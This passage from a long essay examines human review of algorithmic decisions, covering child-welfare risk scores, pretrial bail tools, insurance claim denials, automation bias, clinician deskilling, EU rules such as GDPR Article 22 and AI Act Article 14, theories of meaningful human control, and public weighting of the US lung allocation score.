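The faulty scores were factual errors, which workers could catch by reading the file. Other problems came from the developers' deliberate choices. *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's 2023 examination of a later version of the tool, describes a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. Only the youngest is the alleged victim. Under county policy, the call worker sees one "high risk" label for the household because the oldest child scored 18.

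The county already required workers to consider every child in a household. The tool used the highest score, though it could have displayed three scores or only the alleged victim's. This choice raised everyone's numbers and widened the racial gap. The label applied to 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households. A call worker can reject the label for one family, but the screen doesn't show the three scores behind it.

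The developers also included records of juvenile probation, which appeared for 27 percent of Black households and 9 percent of others. Retraining the model without these records lowered its AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. People who accept both sets of figures could reasonably disagree about whether such a small gain in accuracy justifies using the records, so including them was a value judgment. The developers called their cutoff for choosing variables "rather arbitrary".

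### Did overrides reduce racial gaps?

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with what the tool would have done alone. Investigating every child in the tool's high-risk range would have covered 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

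The comparison somewhat favors the workers, because more children would be investigated under the hypothetical rule. But the gap would still have been 11.7 points if only the mandatory cases, about a quarter of all children, had been investigated. The workers' gap before the tool was 7.8 points, so their overrides mostly kept the tool from widening the existing gap rather than closing it.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the tool more credit. The county reports their estimate that the gap in investigations among the highest-risk families fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, which is a reason for some caution. Both results can be true, because a tool can make decisions about the riskiest families more equal while workers prevent it from widening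 the gap among everyone else.

It is still unclear whether workers were more accurate than the tool. Stapleton and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone would have been 4.5 points more accurate. After the county sent corrected data, they calculated that it would have been 2 points less accurate and withdrew the conclusion.

### Better decisions without obedience

A randomized trial in Colorado shows that a score can help people who often don't follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided whom to investigate. The teams could consult a score similar to Allegheny's for a random selection of families, and they consulted it at least 73 percent of the time.

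Children in the families with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score reduced the work of piecing together a family's history, so the teams could pay more attention to recent changes. The researchers also estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone, but this is less certain because the trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone.

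*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of similar meetings in another Colorado county. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on old records or missed the context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. Children were better off in the trial, even though an agency that judged the tool by how often caseworkers followed its scores would have called both Colorado programs disappointing.

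### Judges and pretrial scores

The Public Safety Assessment rates defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history. Each jurisdiction then turns the ratings into a bail recommendation using its own formula, which reflects local priorities. Two randomized trials have tested what happens when judges see the recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Imai, Shin and colleagues analyzed 9,855 cases from Utah in *Triage Score* (2026). The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares in the two papers.

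| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended release without it | 11% | 72% |
| Judge released without cash bail when the tool recommended against it | 48% | 16% |
| All disagreements, when the judge saw the recommendation | 24% | 52% |
| All disagreements, when the judge did not see it | 30% | 58% |

In both Wisconsin and Utah, seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by only about six percentage points. When they overrode the tool, the Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient than it was, while the Utah judges were usually harsher. A report giving only the total number of overrides would not show this difference.

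It is hard to tell whether overrides help, because when a judge requires bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done without it. The Wisconsin trial partly solved this problem by randomly assigning which cases came with a recommendation, so both groups contained about the same share of people who would offend if released. If the judge released fewer of these people after seeing recommendations, he or she must have required bail from more of them. Researchers can therefore compare the judge's errors with and without the tool, even though they can't count all the errors in either group.

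Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not noticeably change the judge's error rate. Always following them would have made decisions worse, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. The judge's lenient overrides therefore seem to have been useful. The error rate treats needless bail and a missed offense as equally bad, which not everyone would accept. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered only one judge. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found no substantial effect on racial differences, but it found tentative signs that the tool made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores.

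The evidence from Utah on whether overrides helped is weaker. Among people the tool would have released, police rearrested 14.8 percent of those who got cash bail and 11.8 percent of those who did not. The judges may have recognized some riskier defendants, but bail can also change what people do, and people held in jail cannot commit new offenses outside it. Imai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from these raw figures. They also argue that judges, like the doctors in the radiotherapy example, need to know the risk under each option. Bail may prevent an arrest for one defendant and make no difference for another with the same score, so a judge could have a good reason to reject a recommendation even if the predicted risk was correct.

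Research on other courts shows that overrides can be skilled or biased. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that when judges departed from a sentencing tool, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar problem in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants.

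Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little evidence that judges rely too much on these tools, and the effect of Virginia's tool weakened over time. The automation bias seen in experiments is therefore not inevitable at work. But judges have long experience of deciding without a score and are hard to remove from office, unlike most people who approve a computer's output.

### Insurance denials

In the United States, a doctor often has to approve an insurer's decision to deny a claim on medical grounds. In the best-documented case of doctors doing this in bulk, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in 2023, from internal company documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments the company covered for the patient's diagnosis,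 and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches.

Cigna disputed the account, saying the program did not use AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. The figures come from journalists' reading of company records, not from a court. They don't show how many denials were wrong, since a sound list could produce correct denials in most cases. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have been checking whether a particular patient was an exception.

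The allegations against UnitedHealthcare are less settled. A 2023 class action, mentioned in Harvard Magazine, accused the company of denying claims with a flawed algorithm that estimates how long older patients need care after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege a 90 percent error rate, based on how often patients who appeal a denial win. Even if that figure is right, it is not an error rate for all denials, because only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. UnitedHealth says the algorithm does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

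A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Its figures do not show how much of the increase came from software, or how carefully anyone reviewed the denials.

### Workload, targets and blame

The Cigna figures show how workload can turn approval into a formality. A reviewer with 400 cases and eight hours has an average of 72 seconds for each, even if the written policy requires careful consideration. Overriding also tends to take longer than approving. In Allegheny County, where call workers make more than 80 decisions a day, some told researchers they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The county's own research summary reports this, which makes it more credible.

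Managers can also set targets that discourage overrides. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length its program predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of about five hours. An employee who departed further from the prediction would miss the target. A low override rate in that office would reflect the target and would be very weak evidence that the predictions were right.

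Fear of blame has a similar effect. Suppose a clerk expects ten times as much blame for a bad override as for a bad approval. She protects herself best, by the threshold formula, if she overrides only when she is at least 10 / (10 + 1), or 91 percent, sure that the system is wrong. The clinicians who worried about disagreeing with a recommendation stored in a patient's record were describing this problem. Judges may instead feel pressure to override when a tool recommends release, because a released defendant who commits a crime can make the news, while a needlessly jailed one rarely does. This might explain some of the overrides in Utah, but the trial did not test it.

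De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. But accountability can do harm when people have to answer only for disagreeing with the system. An agency could reduce that risk by auditing a random sample of approvals as strictly as it audits overrides.

Better software can make review less tedious, but it can't fix every problem with the job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) reports on eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing a chatbot's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

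After two months, the researchers made six changes. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the chatbot once, but the tutors still doubted that their work had much effect. Their comments had contradicted each other because nobody had decided how the chatbot should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree but cannot supply a standard for the chatbot's behavior. The study was small, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features. It measured how they felt about the work rather than how many errors they caught.

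### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the task without the tool. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that review gets weaker as the AI gets better, because people keep this ability through practice and the AI takes over the work that provides it. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually becomes less able to sense what is missing from them.

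The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, the main kind of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648.

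A fall of six points would matter to patients, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large. The doctors may have lost skill, but there are other possible explanations. They were much busier in the later period, when the centers did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of procedures, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more tired. The study covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, and did not follow them long enough to show whether the effect lasted.

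The study measured how well doctors find growths on their own, which is a different skill from noticing the AI's mistakes, though the two probably overlap. People who never learned the task without AI may be at greater risk than experienced doctors. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this concern about Allegheny County, where the workers who resisted wrong scores had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Nobody yet knows whether workers hired later would do as well.

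The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practice flying without autopilot. A hospital could have doctors work unaided on randomly chosen days and track their detection rates. This would preserve some skill and provide better evidence of whether it was declining, but patients examined on those days would go without any help the AI could have given.

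## What law and theory require of a human reviewer

A hospital whose doctors keep up their skills still has to decide how much time, information and authority to give them when they approve a system's output. Some laws require a person to take part in decisions that use these systems, and philosophers have proposed tests of whether that person is really in control.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

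Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

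An organization could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" each time. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes European regulators who anticipated this and asked for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a company that supplied only a probability. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sent information to its clients, who made the decisions. Jeffrey had proposed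 the same division of labor for the laboratory, the doctor and the veterinarian.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this defense. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depended on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

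A seller's legal duties can therefore depend on how its customers use the score. A high refusal rate among low-scoring applicants is imperfect evidence that lenders rely on the score, because careful loan officers might have refused the same people anyway. A lender could test the score's influence by giving officers the same 100 low-scoring applications with and without it. If they refuse 95 with the score, then 90 refusals without it would mean the score changed few decisions, while 40 would mean it changed most of them.

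### A legal duty to be aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the article's list of five things a reviewer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". The second column of the table lists evidence that could show compliance.

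| What the reviewer must be able to do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Reviewers' results on cases where the system fails |
| "Remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it | How often reviewers accept planted errors |
| Interpret its output correctly | Reviewers' explanations of what a 20 percent score means |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Overrides that took effect, and how managers responded to them |
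| Stop it safely | Records of practice shutdowns |

Sterz and colleagues point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A reviewer who understands a score perfectly could still miss that it came from the wrong patient's blood test.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The amendment also weakened a general duty on companies, which must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

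Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat it as a duty to display a warning. In the flight simulator, teaching students about automation bias only partly solved the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a warning that has no effect should not count as compliance.

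Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch between responsibility and control. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the hospital or bank using the system sets the reviewer's workload. Article 26(2) requires these users to choose reviewers with the "necessary competence, training, and authority", and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier read this as including a duty to address automation bias, though the article does not mention it.

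Proving a violation would be difficult. One bad approval rarely shows bias, so a court would probably need an expert to examine records from many decisions. Time stamps would help, since a reviewer who approves a 40-page file in two seconds cannot have read it.

For some decisions, nobody can measure the bias because people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the software selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75 percent of the men's. The reviewer might still think the selection is fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. If she approves it, an auditor cannot tell from the numbers whether she deferred to the software or applied a different idea of fairness.

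The Act also has an exemption that could defeat the purpose of mentioning automation bias. A provider can conclude from its own assessment that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to "replace or influence" an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then does not apply, even if automation bias makes that review worthless. Where Article 14 does apply, a bank that follows it perfectly could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if the score decides nearly every case.

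### Doctors and insurance denials

Some American states have narrower rules. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes a Washington law passed this year that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. A 2025 Texas law bans using algorithms to deny benefits. Virginia requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions.

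Washington's rule contains a judgment about errors, because it requires a physician to check denials but not approvals. This makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment is worse than wrongly paying for it. An insurer worried about rising premiums might weigh the two errors differently.

A requirement for a physician's review is only as strong as its definition of "review". Physicians signed Cigna's denials, but they did so in batches. A signature alone shows very little about whether a doctor reviewed the case. To show that the review was real, an insurer could also record which parts of the patient's file the doctor opened and what in the file justified the denial. It could also send a sample of denials to a second doctor who does not see the first decision.

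Khan warns that a cursory review can become an "escape clause". Under some bills, a company that has a person review a healthcare document does not have to disclose that it used AI. A stricter 2026 California bill on employment decisions would require managers who use algorithmic recommendations to gather their own evidence about a worker, which would give them something to compare with the recommendation.

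### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers' accounts of meaningful human control developed partly from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies them to AI systems generally.

The first condition, tracking, requires the people and machines together to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains this in terms of what would happen if things were different. If a patient's refusal of intensive care is a good reason not to transfer her, a hospital that tracks this reason would transfer her if she agreed but not if she refused.

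Under the second condition, tracing, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand its abilities and possible effects and be in a position to take moral responsibility for them. Without such a person, even a system that responds perfectly to moral reasons is not under meaningful control. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as saying that this holds "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" such systems may be.

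Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons close to an action, such as a nurse's intention to silence an alert, from more distant ones, such as her wish to spend her time on the patients who need it most. A system can respond perfectly to the first kind and fail to respond to the second, for instance if the silence button always works but the alerts keep sending her to patients who need her less.

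Sterz and colleagues put their conditions on the reviewer instead of the whole system. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they list what a person needs in order to do that:

- causal power, meaning that her actions can change the outcome
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and her options
- self-control, meaning that she can choose an action and carry it out
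- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and weighs other people's interests properly

The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so they describe an effective reviewer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and the degree required depends on the setting.

### A clinician with 30 seconds per alert

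Suppose a hospital's software proposes sending a response team to a patient, and a clinician has 30 seconds to approve or dismiss the proposal. Her screen shows the patient's name, the risk score and the latest vital signs. Reading the whole chart would take three minutes.

| Condition | Does she meet it? |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes, if the software waits for her. No, if it sends the team automatically when time runs out and she is still reading. |
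| Epistemic access | Enough to notice a temperature of 700 °C, but not to find the note explaining that a new drug has raised the patient's pulse. |
| Self-control | Probably at the start of a shift, but less so after 300 alerts. |
| Fitting intentions | Probably, unless her manager judges her by how fast she clears alerts. |

She is therefore good at catching obvious faults but poor at catching errors that only the chart would reveal. The hospital could measure the difference by planting both kinds of error in practice alerts and comparing how many of each she catches in 30 seconds and in three minutes.

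Tracking gives a similar result. If a patient's refusal of intensive care appears only in the chart, the clinician will approve the alert whether or not the refusal is there, so the hospital's decision does not track that reason. Putting the refusal on the alert screen could fix this without giving the clinician more time.

Tracing gives a different result, because the person who understands the system can be someone other than the clinician. If an engineer or a member of the hospital's safety committee understands the software and accepts responsibility for how the ward uses it, the hospital may satisfy the condition even though the clinician knows almost nothing about how the software works. That is a reasonable way to judge the hospital as a whole, but a poor reason to tell patients that the clinician is checking the software.

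A fixed limit of 30 seconds per alert is also worse than an average of 30 seconds. Either way, she reviews 120 alerts in an hour. But with an average, if she could clear 100 easy alerts in 10 seconds each, she would have more than two minutes for each of the other 20. This helps only if she can tell which alerts are easy, and an alert that looks easy may be the one with the hidden note.

### Green's study of 41 policies

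Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance and other official materials on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

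Green finds two flaws in the policies. The first is that most evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask. He cites harmful overrides by judges and experiments in which explanations and training failed to solve the problem. He also sees a basic problem with the job itself. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

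The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system easier to defend. Austria's employment service praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations. Green finds similar reasoning in the Loomis case, where the court relied on judges' discretion to make COMPAS acceptable and upheld the sentence because the score had not changed it. Green objects that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that never changes a decision is useless. This is a fair criticism of the court's reason for upholding the sentence, but it applies less well to the other uses of scores that the court allowed.

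The evidence for the first flaw has become more mixed since Green wrote. The Colorado trial, for example, suggests that child welfare teams can use a score well, and Green had already noted that Allegheny County's call workers overrode many wrong scores. The second flaw does not depend on how well reviewers perform. Even a perfect reviewer could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because officials could cite her as proof that it was safe. Green's examples show officials doing this, but not how often an agency would have abandoned a tool without that argument.

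### Approval before a system is used

Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone and proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes system before using it. The agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system is, as many critics say of police facial recognition. If the use passes that check, the agency would consider how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

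| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must be open to inspection and have passed tests of accuracy and fairness, and its label must validly measure the outcome that matters. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test both claims with ordinary people first and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring after launch.

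The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need City Council approval before using surveillance technology.

Green's proposal improves on case-by-case review by putting the burden of proof on an agency, which can run a trial before launch, rather than on a clinician with 30 seconds. The process would be slow and expensive, though, and a council can approve a bad system or lack the expertise to question a vendor's evidence. Early tests may also mislead, since online workers often don't behave like experienced staff. Green accepts that human oversight may still be useful where evidence supports it, so his proposal would add a level of oversight above case-by-case review and would not always replace it.

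### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) quotes Elish's point that a moral crumple zone protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

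Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department had chosen to use it.

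The investigators could have been more thorough, as Green agrees. Under the account by Sterz and colleagues, several people can share responsibility, so blaming the detective need not excuse the chief. The clinician with 30 seconds has a better defense. If she meant well and had no chance to read the note that would have changed her decision, she lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires. A hospital cannot fairly give her too little time to find an error and then blame her for missing it. She might still be at fault if she knew the limit was unsafe and told nobody.

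People seem to notice when they lack real control. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants with a meaningful choice. Feeling less responsible may make a reviewer less careful, though it does not prove that the reviewer is less responsible. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that when operators are not at fault, accountability may move to designers who failed to understand their system.

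Another California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That would stop hospitals from shifting liability for the system's errors onto their staff, but a blanket exemption could also cover a doctor who had plenty of time and never looked at the chart. A fairer rule would make protection depend on whether the employer gave the reviewer the time, information and authority to check the system's output.

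### The case for human sign-off

Supporters of sign-off can accept most of this criticism and still have three good arguments. One is accountability, since a patient can ask a named doctor for reasons, and a doctor who expects the question may check more carefully. But a hospital could also name the manager who approved the software and set the 30-second limit, since that manager has more control over most of the software's errors.

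Another reason for human review is that people need somewhere to contest a mistake. A woman whose credit file contains someone else's debt needs to reach a person who can listen to her and change the result. Article 22 provides for this through rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. Green replies that such rights leave the work to people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the time or knowledge to appeal. A review before the decision takes effect can help people who would never have complained.

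The third argument is that a reviewer may prevent rare but terrible failures, even if she lowers average accuracy. Suppose a welfare office makes 10,000 automated decisions, of which 10 wrongly cut off a family's income for months because the software used someone else's records. A reviewer catches six of these but wrongly overturns 50 correct decisions, each of which delays a payment by a week. Errors rise from 10 to 54, so she would appear harmful in a study of accuracy. But if losing months of income is more than about 8.3 (50/6) times as bad as a week's delay, her review does more good than harm.

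Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as perhaps the final safeguard against AI's risks, but they warn that it can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The welfare example depends on the reviewer catching six failures in 10,000 decisions, and people are bad at spotting very rare errors. Software can more reliably catch some gross failures, such as a name that does not match the record. A person is most useful for catching failures that nobody thought to program a check for, if she has time to notice them.

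## What approving cases one at a time cannot reach

Even a reviewer with plenty of time judges only the cases that reach her. Other people chose the label, the loss function and the threshold before she started work, and those choices also affect people whose records she never opens.

### What a perfect reviewer would miss

The argument that her approval cannot govern those choices has three premises:

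1. Developers and managers fix the label, loss function and threshold in advance, for every case.
2. The effects of those choices show only across many cases.
3. A reviewer sees one case at a time, and often only the cases that the system flags.

If all three are true, approving a case neither tests the choices nor shows that the reviewer agrees with them.

This argument combines points that several writers make separately. Gaube and colleagues come closest to it. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for problems across many cases and redesign the system. They think fairness between groups should be monitored across many decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that reviewing only totals has the opposite weakness, because reviewers notice harm to an individual late.

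Suppose a clinician in the invented ward of 1,000 patients must approve each alert before a team visits the patient, and she never makes a mistake. At a threshold of 0.30, she prevents every needless visit. But she never sees the 880 patients the system does not flag, 50 of whom will deteriorate.

The clinician's review even changes which threshold is best. The ward nurse, who would accept two false alarms for each patient caught, preferred 0.30 when every false alarm meant a needless visit. Now a false alarm means only reading a chart. If that is a tenth of the burden of a visit, lowering the threshold to 0.10 adds 230 charts, equivalent to 23 visits, and catches 30 more patients. The nurse should now prefer 0.10, but the clinician can't change the threshold by approving alerts.

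An approval also doesn't show what the clinician thinks of the threshold. If a patient has a 60 percent risk, the nurse and the patient's daughter would both approve a visit, even though the nurse's threshold would be about 33 percent and the daughter's about 9 percent.

### How far the premises hold

An expert can apply her own threshold to the cases she sees. She might dismiss an alert for a patient with a 35 percent risk because she acts only above 50 percent, or because she has adjusted the threshold to the patient's values, as focus groups described by Stanford HAI wanted doctors to do. But she can only raise the system's threshold this way. If she would act at 10 percent, she gets no alerts about the 230 patients who score between 10 and 30 percent.

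A single case can sometimes expose a bad label. If a benefits officer opens a flagged claim and finds that the claimant misread the form, she can see that an inaccurate claim is not the same as fraud. But she can't tell from that claim how often this happens, or whether it happens more to people who speak little English.

Software could help her learn more from each case. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that checks every output by comparing the person with similar hypothetical people, and warns the reviewer if the system would treat them differently. That could reveal unfair treatment that she would otherwise need hundreds of cases to notice. It would not reveal a bad label, because a system can apply one consistently to everyone. The monitor also requires someone to decide which people count as similar.

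An agency can pool its staff's decisions to find patterns that nobody could see in a single case. In the United States, candidates for each donated lung are ranked by a score that combines their predicted survival with points for other factors, such as age, blood type and distance from the donor. Sometimes a lung goes to someone out of that order. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, found that such departures had increased, and that the increase coincided with the introduction of the current score in 2023 (*Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*).

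However, the pattern did not show what was wrong. The score might have given too little weight to the difficulty of moving lungs long distances, or staff might have put convenience ahead of patients with a stronger claim. Pooled decisions can also hide a problem. Doctors who reviewed patients for the care program that used cost as a proxy for illness barely changed the share of Black patients, so an analyst who looked only at their overrides would have had little reason to suspect the label.

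Some reviewers also see unflagged cases and can correct the system's misses. Allegheny County's call workers decide on every report they screen, whatever its score, and doctors in Toronto visit patients who have not set off an alert. The argument is strongest for systems that send a person only flagged cases, as Cigna's did when doctors signed off on claims that had failed its check.

Reviewers can sometimes notice a bad label or correct a miss, but their approvals are not evidence that anyone has judged the label, loss function or threshold acceptable. Green's proposal that agencies justify a system before using it would give someone the opportunity to judge those choices, but it does not settle how to weigh the errors.

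### Asking the public to set the weights

The designers of the US lung score asked the public to help decide how much each of its goals should count. Weimer, a policy scholar, lists five goals: fewer deaths on the waiting list, longer survival after transplant, better chances for patients who are hard to match, priority for groups such as children, and efficient placement of organs. People who agree on every prediction can still disagree about how to weigh these goals.

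The designers began by working out which priorities the old rules reflected. UNOS, a nonprofit that helps run the transplant system, inferred them from thousands of past rankings. In 2020 it also had people compare the goals in pairs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the allocation rules with advice from a committee, and OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2020) reports the results to that committee.

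| | Old rules | Committee | Public exercise | Score adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on efficient placement | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on the candidate's age | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Urgency's share when weighed against survival after transplant | 67% | 75% | About 50% in several groups | 50% |

Efficient placement had such a large weight because the old rules offered lungs first to candidates near the donor. Once people saw the figure, few seem to have wanted the weight to be that large. After the change, the median distance between donor and transplant hospital rose from 192 to 385 nautical miles, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year*.

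The public and the committee disagreed about urgency, and the final score matches what several public groups wanted. This does not prove that the exercise changed the committee's mind, because the period for measuring survival after a transplant also changed. The committee had planned to use one year, but the final score uses five, and a longer period gives a better reason to value survival.

Nearly 200 people took part, but only 57 were in the patient group, which included relatives and donors. Many of the patients lived near Washington, DC, because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. UNOS staff prioritized well-informed participants over a very large sample. That choice is reasonable for a difficult task, but it makes the exercise weak evidence of what American patients want.

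People who set the weights also leave other value judgments to experts. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) notes that a candidate expected to live at least a year without a transplant gets less than 10 percent of the urgency points, while one expected to live only a few days gets all of them. Someone who wanted urgency to count as much as survival might not have wanted such a steep scale.

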